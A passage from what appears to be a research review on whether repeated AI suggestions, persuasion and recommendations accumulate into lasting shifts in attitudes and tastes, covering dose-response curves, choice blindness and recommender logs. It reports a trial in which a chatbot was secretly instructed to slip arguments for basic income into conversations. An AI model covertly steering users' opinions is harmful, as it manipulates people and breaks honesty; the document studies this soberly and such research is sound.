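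The researchers would also have to measure attitudes before the first session and again some months after the last. The follow-up would distinguish a lasting change in attitude from an answer that matches a recent essay. An essay written without an assistant, or a decision about whether to give money to a campaign on the issue, would also help distinguish them. Surveying some participants just before and just after each session would show how much of the previous session's shift remained and how much the new session added. Others should answer only at the start and end, in case frequent questions themselves change opinions.

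Another group should use an unmodified commercial assistant for their everyday writing, because the 12-week task brings up the topic every week, which may rarely happen in real life.

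## Whether repeated messages have additive effects

Repeated messages have additive effects if each one moves a person as far as the first did. The effect of a year of messages could then be predicted by multiplying the effect of one. The accumulation view can hold without strict additivity, but only if later messages keep adding something. Older research on liking, belief and advertising suggests that they add less and less. The eight-week chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues is the most direct test with an AI system, but its participants received too few persuasive messages to show how the effect changes with repetition.

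### Three possible curves

Suppose someone receives a slanted message once a week, the first message moves them 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the effects don't fade. The total for the year depends on the dose-response curve. If the curve is linear, n messages move the person n points. If it is logarithmic, they move the person log₂(n + 1) points, so each message adds less than the one before. A third curve rises and then falls, because people who tire of a message start to turn against it. The table models this curve as n·e^(−(n−1)/10), which peaks at the tenth message.

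| Curve | Shift after 1 message | After 10 | After 26 | After 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 10 | 26 | 52 |
| Levels off (logarithmic) | 1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Rises, then falls | 1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the first message's effect by 52 gives the right total for the straight line, but a total about nine times too large for the logarithmic curve. A second year of messages would add another 52 points on the straight line, if the scale were long enough, but only 1 point on the logarithmic curve.

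How much it helps to send fewer messages also depends on the curve. Halving the number of messages halves the year's shift on the straight line, but reduces it only from 5.7 points to 4.8 on the logarithmic curve. On the curve that rises and falls, half as many messages leave the person further from where they started than the full number would. A survey at the end of the year would also miss that curve's 4-point shift in the tenth week, when the person may have voted or signed a contract.

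### Liking and belief

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) credits the mere-exposure effect to the psychologist Robert Zajonc. In early experiments on the effect, students saw Chinese characters up to 25 times each, for about two seconds at a time, and then guessed whether each one meant something good or bad. The more often they had seen a character, the better they rated its meaning, with ratings rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

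A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise with repeated exposure and then fall. According to Hassan and Barber, the peak comes at about 62 exposures. The pattern held for things people saw but not for sounds, so it may be a poor guide to music recommenders. It is also unclear what counts as a repetition in a feed. If every short clip counts as another exposure to the same format, a regular user passes 62 within days, and most of the effect on their taste for the format has already happened. But if each clip counts as something new, the curve starts again every time.

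Hassan and Barber studied belief instead of liking. In their second experiment, 57 people spent about an hour reading trivia, such as the claim that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. Each statement appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, participants rated how truthful they found these statements and some new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen | Average truth rating | Change per additional exposure |
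|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.017 |

The first exposure accounted for half of the total gain, and no difference beyond nine exposures was statistically significant. Each additional exposure must have had a weaker effect. Fading between exposures can't explain the flattening, because participants encountered all the repetitions in one session and gave their ratings a week later. For about one in seven participants, ratings didn't rise with repetition.

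The curve might be less flat outside the laboratory. Hassan and Barber's participants sat through 443 trials and may have been bored by the end, whereas someone using an assistant might see the same claim once a day. Preliminary results from their laboratory suggest that repetition has a larger effect when the exposures are spread out.

Finding a claim more believable is also different from wanting something. But the effect isn't limited to trivia. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists experiments that found it for opinions, moral judgements and product claims, and *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) still detected it a month after the first exposure.

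### When repetition backfires

Truth ratings levelled off in these experiments, but repeating a persuasive message too many times can make it less persuasive. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had 193 students listen to an argument for more university funding once, three times or five times. Some students heard that tuition would not rise as a result, and others that it would rise by $70 a quarter. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the study, the message was most persuasive after a moderate number of repetitions.

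The students also listed their thoughts, and negative thoughts first became rarer and then more common as the number of hearings increased. The number of arguments a student remembered was almost unrelated to how far their opinion moved. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that moderate repetition gives people time to see the merits of an argument, while further repetition bores them or makes them feel pushed.

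The decline seems to start later for advertisements. In *Advertising Repetition*, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures, while recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth. Repeating an advertisement can therefore have additive effects on recall without having additive effects on attitudes. WARC, a marketing information service, reports research by Burton and colleagues in which consumers tolerated more than ten exposures. Burton and colleagues think this is partly because people now encounter much more media.

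Repeating a claim can make people believe it more but trust its source less. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, in which a newspaper interview stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Familiarity increased readers' belief in the claim. But readers also saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim.

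A chatbot could delay this reaction by rewording an argument each time and attaching it to a different question. This might make the argument seem less true than repeating it word for word, since exact repetition seems to have the strongest effect on perceived truth. The figure of ten exposures from advertising can't be applied to chatbots, because theories of repetition don't predict when the decline should begin. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, point out that these theories largely don't specify how negative responses develop.

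Repetition may also make a shift last longer. In an older experiment, attitude changes persisted better over four weeks when people had heard the message five times instead of once, particularly if the source seemed credible. In the model of pushes and retention, repetition would then raise retention even as each push weakened.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues gave participants four weeks to get used to the chatbot before the covert persuasion began. The hidden instruction then told the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes.

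The resulting shift was 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) after one openly persuasive conversation. When the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The covert arguments shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

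Eight weeks of influence achieved a tenth of what one conversation did, but this is weaker evidence against additivity than it first appears, because very little of the covert persuasion reached anyone. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the people assigned to it had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the platform. The share then rose to 60%. Even when the topic came up, the chatbot sometimes failed to argue its assigned side, and it argued that side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person.

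The arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. As a rough estimate, if 212 words moved attitudes by 0.36 SD and the effect were proportional to the number of words, 1.2 conversations with 54 words each would move them by about 0.11 SD. The observed shift is less than a third of that, and even the top of its confidence interval is below 0.11 SD. So either brief asides persuade less per word than a sustained argument does, or some of their effect had worn off before the survey.

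The chatbot's abilities are unlikely to be the reason. In a separate test with newly recruited participants, one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with one of the trial's two models and 0.82 SD with the other. The model with the larger effect belongs to the Claude family, which Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

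Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, but measured the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks, when someone's last conversation about basic income might have been weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. These groups depended on what participants chose to talk about, so the difference may have other causes, but it is consistent with the effect fading within days.

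The researchers' side experiment on social media also suggests that the effect fades. The initial shift of 0.17 SD had shrunk to 0.03 SD about nine weeks after they removed the instruction. They had planned to measure attitudes to basic income again four weeks after the main trial, but cancelled the follow-up because the effect was already so small.

Velez and colleagues looked for a dose-response relationship. They used each person's conversations before the trial to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The group with more conversations moved no further than the group with fewer. However, if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the expected gap between the groups would be only about 0.03 SD, well within the margin of error.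 The comparison therefore can't distinguish an effect that grows steadily with each conversation from one that stops growing after the first.

### How far the result reaches

The trial makes it unlikely that a slant in one conversation out of thirty can shift opinion on a subject like basic income by more than about 0.07 SD in two months. It is weaker evidence about effects over a year. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 SD and nothing faded, the total after a year would be 0.22 SD. Using the top of the confidence interval, it would be 0.45 SD, a larger shift than the open conversation produced. Fading would make the total much smaller, as in the earlier calculation that put the ceiling at about 0.11 SD.

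Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on polarised issues. People's views on which running shoes to buy, or how long a video should be, are probably weaker still, and repetition may affect them differently. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) found that repeating a message made people weigh its arguments more carefully when the issue affected them personally, and less carefully when it did not. People might therefore be least likely to reject a repeated weak argument on matters they think are unimportant. In Velez and colleagues' trial, though, covert persuasion had no larger effect on people whose initial views were close to neutral.

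The evidence has a bigger gap for topics that come up every day. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of the trial's conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, but someone who plans meals with an assistant may ask about food in half of their conversations. At ten conversations a week, the assistant would have 40 chances in eight weeks to favour certain dishes or brands. If each of those conversations had the effect of a persuasive conversation in the trial, roughly 0.03 SD, the total would be 1.2 SD if the effects added up linearly but only 0.16 SD if they followed a logarithmic curve. The shape of the curve therefore matters far more for frequent topics than it did for basic income.

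A company that made its chatbot argue more often would also risk losing customers. Even the restrained version in the trial made people slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD), although they used it as much as the control group did. This deterrent is weaker if users don't recognise the influence as persuasion, and few would recognise a recipe suggestion as persuasion.

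The trial also tested only arguments against what people already thought, whereas training on users' approval tends to reward commercial assistants more for agreeing with users. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that tested arguments both for and against people's views. Conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy could reduce people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that a chatbot arguing for someone's view made them more confident.

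This counts against the idea that agreement quickly entrenches opinions, but it doesn't test what happens when an assistant agrees with someone hundreds of times. Regular agreement might also preserve views that would otherwise have changed, an effect that only a comparison with a control group could reveal.

### A month of conversations about fake news

Few experiments have brought the same people back for several AI conversations. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to correct their mistakes. Finally, they judged new items without help.

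Participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 23.0% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, though the paper also gives the starting figure as 20.9%. Rani and colleagues measured agreement by searching the conversations for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense". Most of the increase came between the first and second sessions, and the difference between the second and third was not statistically significant. The effect may be leveling off, but three sessions are too few to establish this.

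Participants' growing agreement with the chatbot does not necessarily mean they became more susceptible to it. The researchers had removed every news item that the chatbot misjudged in testing, so participants may have learned, correctly, that it was usually right. The study had no group that did the task without AI. Another 28 people dropped out, and if they included the people the chatbot annoyed, the rise in agreement partly reflects who stayed.

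The chatbot's influence within a session did not fade over the three sessions. Talking with it improved participants' accuracy by 22 percentage points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. But each session used different news items, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second conversation about the same claim would have changed belief any further.

People's accuracy on new items straight after the conversations did fall, by 15.3 percentage points from the first session to the last, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not decline significantly. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness may explain the difference.

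Repeated conversations could also change how much weight people give to the source, as participants' growing regard for their chatbot in *Tailored to you* suggests. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before any persuasion began. Covert persuasion then had an estimated effect of 0.060 SD on people who trusted the platform and 0.021 SD on those who did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, but if a larger study confirmed it, growing trust would offset some of the flattening seen in the older research, where the source usually had no history with the audience.

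The clearest example of AI influence growing with repeated exposure is still Glickman and Sharot's face-judging experiment, in which participants' bias increased over 300 trials. The AI's slant was present in every trial, the trials followed one another quickly, and participants had to commit to an answer each time. In the basic income trial, by contrast, a typical participant encountered the slant once or twice in two months while thinking about something else.

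### Measuring the curve

A trial that measures the curve has to control how many slanted messages people get, which requires a topic they raise often. For instance, researchers could recruit people who ask an assistant about meals most days, and have it favour vegetarian dishes in 0, 8, 24 or 64 of its replies over eight weeks and be even-handed in the rest. Comparing only one dose with a control group would not be enough, because the result would fit any of the three curves.

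The table gives the expected shifts in preferences, assuming that one slanted reply moves them by 0.03 SD, that the curves have the same shapes as before, and that the effects don't fade.

| Curve | Shift after 8 slanted replies | After 24 | After 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.24 SD | 0.72 SD | 1.9 SD |
| Levels off (logarithmic) | 0.10 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Rises, then falls | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.00 SD |

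If the researchers measured preferences beforehand as precisely as Velez and colleagues did, they would need about 450 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the logarithmic curve's rise between 8 and 64 replies. Including a group that got only one slanted reply would take far more people, about 3,600 per group to detect a shift of 0.03 SD, and the other doses are enough to tell the curves apart.

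Two additions would cover the main gaps in the existing evidence. Some of the people assigned to eight replies should get them all in one day, and the others one a week, to test whether spacing matters. The researchers should also randomly assign the direction of the slant, so that among people who already prefer vegetarian food, the assistant favours it for some and meat for others. Each direction needs its own control group, since people with strong initial preferences may drift towards the average anyway.

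To tell whether later replies have less influence or the influence of earlier replies fades, the researchers should stop giving some participants slanted replies after four weeks and keep measuring their preferences. Purchases would be better evidence than a questionnaire, as long as the assistant isn't also choosing what participants buy. The researchers should record who notices the slant and who stops using the assistant, and keep surveying those who leave. Otherwise, the group receiving the most slanted replies would gradually lose the participants who reacted against them, and an effect that declines at high doses could appear to level off.

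## Whether accepting a suggestion changes the preference itself

Accepting a suggestion is a choice, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing a thing makes people like it more. If so, accepting a suggestion could change a preference more than merely reading it would. Experiments that avoid an old statistical mistake suggest that this choice-induced preference change is real but modest. There is much less evidence that it builds up over repeated choices.

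Psychologists have two theories of why people come to like an option more after choosing it. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and thoughts conflict. A person who picks one of two equally attractive jobs gives up the other job's good points and has to live with the chosen job's bad points. Deciding that the chosen job was better relieves the discomfort. On this theory, hard choices between similar options should change preferences most.

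According to self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem put forward in 1967, a choice can change a preference without causing any discomfort. People often have only a vague idea of what they like, so they infer it from their own behaviour, much as they would infer what a stranger likes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it. She concludes that she must have had a good reason and buys it again. She may have forgotten that she was in a rush that day, or that the shampoo was on offer.

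Dissonance theory and self-perception theory lead to different expectations about AI suggestions. Tapping a suggested reply or leaving a default in place rarely involves a painful sacrifice, so it should cause little dissonance. But the user can still infer a liking from remembering the choice or from seeing a label such as "bought before". If self-perception is at work, even trivial acceptances could change the user's preference.

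### Brehm's experiment and its flaw

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of household objects, choose between two that they had rated about the same, and then rate everything again. Ratings of the chosen object rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. Psychologists repeated the experiment for half a century with similar results. In 2010 Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's liking had changed.

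Their argument starts from the fact that ratings are noisy. Suppose people truly like half the objects at 6 out of 10 and the other half at 8, and any single rating is one point too high or too low. Two objects that both receive a 7 could be two 6s, two 8s or one of each. In this example, people choose the one they truly like more, and their second ratings are right on average.

| True liking of the two objects | Average second rating of the chosen one | Average second rating of the rejected one |
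|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the four equally likely cases | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The chosen object seems to have risen by half a point and the rejected one to have fallen by the same amount, although no one's tastes changed. The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings did not capture.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the free-choice experiment with fixed preferences and found that hard choices still produced a much larger apparent change in preference than easy ones. This weakens the evidence for dissonance theory, because researchers had treated that difference as support for it.

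Chen and Risen measured the false effect by changing the order of the steps. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Among the half who chose between the two rankings, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other students chose after the second ranking, but the print they went on to choose had already gained 1.75 places. The difference between the groups could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a difference just short of statistical significance.

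### Choices that reveal nothing

Another way to avoid the flaw is to make sure the choice can't reflect what people like. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. They then told participants that the names of two places would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the left or the right one. In fact, the screen flashed only meaningless symbols. After each pick, it showed which place the participant had supposedly chosen.

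Participants later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen, while their ratings of the rejected places did not change. When a computer openly made the choice for 39 other people, neither set of ratings changed. The effect therefore seems to depend on people believing that they made the choice themselves.

The samples were small, and blind choices don't always have this effect. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports an experiment in which 44 people chose blindly between landscape pictures, with no detectable change in their ratings. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had addressed Chen and Risen's objection and found an effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43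 such studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign of publication bias.

The effect of 0.40 isn't directly comparable to the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues measured after an openly persuasive conversation, because the units differ. Velez and colleagues compared the shift with how much opinions differ between people, while these studies compare it with how much people's ratings move between two sittings, which is usually less. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the difference between the groups works out at about d = 0.38, which meant the two prints moved one extra place apart in a ranking of 15.

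Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested choices with real money and found no effect of choosing an option on later preference for it. In their experiment, 586 people first made eight choices between two lotteries, one of which was plainly better, for instance because it offered the same prizes with better odds. The researchers randomly decided whether a given lottery would be the better or the worse of its pair, and so whether a sensible person would choose it. People then chose between each of these lotteries and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Those who had earlier chosen the lotteries picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

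This result counts against the idea that every choice changes the chooser's preferences. It is weaker evidence against the two theories, because an obvious choice causes no dissonance and people know why they took the better odds. However, many of the experiments that did find an effect, including those by Sharot and colleagues, used imaginary choices. The effect may shrink when people have to live with what they pick.

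### Three years later

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) followed up with people who had chosen between holiday destinations two and a half to three years earlier. Participants still rated the places they had picked in hard choices higher than they had before choosing, and the researchers found no sign that the shift had shrunk. A computer's choices had no such effect.

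This finding is a poor basis for estimating retention, although at face value it implies that retention was almost complete. Only 18 people came back, nine of whom had made their own choices. Izuma and Murayama add that the comparison group made its choices three years after its first ratings, when both choices and ratings may have been noisier, and that the paper reports no significant difference between the groups at the later date. The finding is still a good reason to run a larger follow-up.

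### Defending choices that people never made

Some researchers change the outcome of a choice after the person has made it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, even counting people who mentioned only at the end that something had seemed odd. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

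The participants then chose again from the same pairs, this time without swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs but in only 56.6% of the swapped ones. When they had missed the swap, they picked the same face only 43.8% of the time, so they now chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. The swaps also affected ratings at the end of the experiment, when participants saw the faces one at a time.

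The experimenter swapped pairs at random, so existing tastes can't explain the gap between 93.3% and 56.6%. The figure for unnoticed swaps is less reliable, since people with a weak preference were probably more likely to miss the swap. Participants also held the wrong photograph and talked about its merits, so both the extra attention and the belief that they had chosen it may have contributed to the shift.

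Choice blindness occurs outside the laboratory too. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the samples. Shoppers noticed at most half of the switches, even between flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Choice blindness also affects moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, reversed two of each participant's answers on a paper survey, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had written moments earlier.

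The best evidence that such changes last comes from Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In the first of two experiments, 140 people at Lund University marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants had to read the answers out and confirm them, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants could correct any answer with a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

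A week later, both groups' attitudes still leaned towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. The researchers got the same results with 232 new participants. Because they had assigned people to the two groups at random, this is good evidence that when people mistakenly think a view is their own, arguing for it makes them more likely to adopt it. Johansson told the podcast Social Science Bites (2023) that the apparent source of an opinion matters because people who think a view comes from themselves assume there must be good reasons for it.

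Accepting a switched choice does not always change the preference itself. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* examined what people said after failing to notice a switch in their investment or pension choices. Only 20% of the responses implied a significant change of preference, and 62% kept to the original one. Taya and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found no sign of a preference change in ratings of faces after two weeks.

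Studies of voting intentions have found mixed results. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues that divided the left from the right (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such shift in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Their participants also felt less confident about the altered answers than the genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. People may therefore sense that a view isn't quite theirs without being able to say why.

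### Recommendations and the feeling of choosing

Recommender systems can influence what people say they like before they make any choice. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes, on how a system's displayed predictions affect people's preferences. They treat the influence as anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports related experiments with digital songs. Randomly assigned recommendations changed how much participants were willing to pay, even after the analysis controlled for their tastes.

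Anchoring and choice-induced change could work together. A listener might try a song partly because the app predicts they will give it 4.5 stars, rate it higher because of that prediction, and like it a little more because they picked it. If the app then treats the rating as independent evidence of their taste, it will recommend similar songs. The experiments with songs and programmes support only the anchoring effect.

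Acceptance isn't necessary for influence, since writers who refused every suggestion from a biased assistant still moved towards its view. The choice experiments suggest that acceptance might add an effect of its own, because participants' liking didn't change when they knew a computer had made the choice. A video that starts automatically should therefore have less of this effect than one the viewer taps on, and a sentence that a writer accepts with the tab key may feel more like their own than one an editor inserts. *Reactive Writers* described people rewording a suggestion or adding an example from their own life, which resembles the explaining that strengthened the shift in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments.

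This is a problem for the stepwise-choice view. When people can easily decline a prompt, they feel that the decision was theirs, and that feeling seems to be why the choice changes their preferences. Being easy to decline, which lets an influence pass the per-interaction test, could therefore also make it more effective. So far this is an inference from experiments with holiday destinations and faces, but researchers could easily test it by having an assistant insert text automatically for some writers and offer the same text to others for approval.

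The effect should also be larger when people have little idea what they want. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choices changed preferences most often when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain. This fits the contrast between holiday destinations that people had rated equally and lotteries with printed odds. Someone choosing a first podcast, a paint colour or a phrase for a condolence card is probably more open to this change than someone ordering their usual coffee.

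### From one choice to the next

The effect compounds only if a changed preference alters the next choice and that choice changes the preference further. In the second round of choices between faces, people often chose the face they wrongly believed they had picked before, which demonstrates the first step. It doesn't show whether the second choice strengthened the preference again. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, Sharot has suggested that repeatedly endorsing the same political party may entrench the preference for a long time, but her experiments did not test repeated endorsements.

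Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, modelled how choices and preferences influence each other. After every choice, a simulated person's tastes move slightly towards the features of what they chose, particularly those that set it apart from the alternative. The simulated person starts with no favourite between two kinds of item, such as two beers that taste alike but have different labels. A few early choices happen to favour one kind, and over 10,000 choices this grows into a strong preference. Hornsby and Love caution that real people are unlikely to become so extreme, because real options overlap more and events such as a product going out of stock push people to try something else.

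Their experiments with people tested a related prediction, that a choice also changes preferences for things associated with it. They asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. Each politician then revealed a randomly assigned position on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale from 1 to 100, median agreement with the right-wing position was 56 among people whose candidate held it and 39 among people whose candidate held the left-wing one. The effect was clear among Republicans but too small to be certain among Democrats. Participants answered immediately, with their candidate's face beside the scale, so some may have been expressing loyalty to him. If the effect is real, people who choose an assistant for its friendly tone might also come to agree more with its opinions.

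Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. A self-reinforcing preference would produce this pattern, but Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. Suppose half of a brand's customers buy it on 90% of their shopping trips and the other half on 50%, and none of them ever change. Among customers who bought it last time, 76% will buy it again. Among those who bought it on each of the last five trips, 88% will, because customers with a long run of purchases are more likely to be the ones who preferred the brand more strongly all along. The same problem affects any attempt to detect drift from a record of clicks or accepted suggestions.

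People can also find a repeated choice hard to give up without liking it any more than before. Kanwal and Tran point to research on escalation of commitment, in which people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. A user who has spent a year training an assistant might stay with it for that reason.

Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how much the strength of the initial preference could matter if choices did reinforce themselves. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between short clips and articles, which start with the same number of points. The chance of choosing either one equals its share of the points, and each choice adds a point to the chosen option. The table gives the average share of clips in the long run if an app gets the person to choose clips the first few times and then stops influencing them.

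| Points each option starts with | No choices steered | First choice steered | First five choices steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak preference) | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 20 (settled preference) | 50% | 51% | 56% |

Points from past choices never fade in this model, so it probably exaggerates how long early choices matter. Defenders of the stepwise-choice view can point to a safeguard in the model. A person who declines a clip and opens an article adds a point to articles, so refusing strengthens the alternative. But suggestions have the most influence early on, when a new user has the least reason to refuse them.

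## Whether recommender systems narrow or shift tastes over time

Recommender systems clearly change what people watch, play and buy, sometimes within days, but it is much harder to establish whether they change what people like. The longest studies use logs, which record choices among options the recommender arranged, and most experiments that avoid this problem last only a few weeks.

### Measuring how narrow someone's choices are

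Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, measured the breadth of people's podcast listening with Shannon entropy. It is low when someone keeps to a few categories and high when they spread their listening evenly. If s is the share of listening in a category, then

H = −Σ s ln(s),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Someone who plays ten comedy podcasts scores 0. Nine comedy podcasts and one about news give 0.33, and five of each give 0.69. An even spread over the 13 categories that Spotify used would give 2.56.

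Entropy can't show whether a taste has shifted. A listener who replaces comedy and news with sport and true crime, in the same proportions, keeps the same score. Entropy also doesn't measure how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often gets the same score as someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant equally often.

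Their own measure places songs on a kind of map where songs that often share a playlist lie close together. It then averages how similar each song a person played is to the centre of all the songs they played. A listener whose songs all lie at the same point scores 1, and a broader listener scores lower. This handles the Gregorian chant better, but it still measures how broad a person's listening is, not the direction in which it changes.

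### Why logs mislead

People who follow recommendations differ from people who don't, and the same person may use them for different purposes. Anderson and colleagues suggest that listeners might turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something new. Recommended listening would then look narrower even if the recommender had no effect on anyone.

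A log records consumption, which can change for reasons unrelated to taste. A new parent may play lullabies every night for a year without coming to like them. Tastes also drift on their own, so a log covering several years will show some narrowing or widening whatever the system does.

Changes in which people appear in the log can also distort a trend. Anderson and colleagues found that listeners with broad habits were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than equally active listeners with narrow habits. Suppose half of a service's listeners are narrow, with an entropy of 1, and half are broad, with an entropy of 2. If 40% of the narrow listeners and 20% of the broad ones leave, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.57 even though nobody's listening has changed. Following the same people throughout avoids this, but the result then applies only to those who stay.

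### Early studies of films and music

Nguyen (2014) studied MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any. They used tags describing each film's content to measure how alike the films in a block were.

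The films that users rated became more alike over time whether or not they took recommendations, but less so among those who did. Nguyen concludes that people's choices narrow naturally as their preferences develop, and that recommendations can slow this narrowing. But users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more curious about films to begin with. The recommendations also became narrower as people rated more films.

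In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar reproduced this pattern in a simulation. Each user chose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Adding a recommender reduced this narrowing but made different users' choices more alike.

Anderson and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying Spotify users in July 2019, separating songs that people had chosen from songs that an algorithm or a curated playlist had supplied. For the vast majority of users, the songs they chose themselves were more varied than the ones supplied to them. The researchers also compared July 2018 with July 2019 and found that people whose listening broadened had moved towards playlists in their own libraries and away from radio and ready-made playlists. That could mean that recommendations had been narrowing what they listened to, or that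 their tastes broadened first and they then made playlists of the new music.

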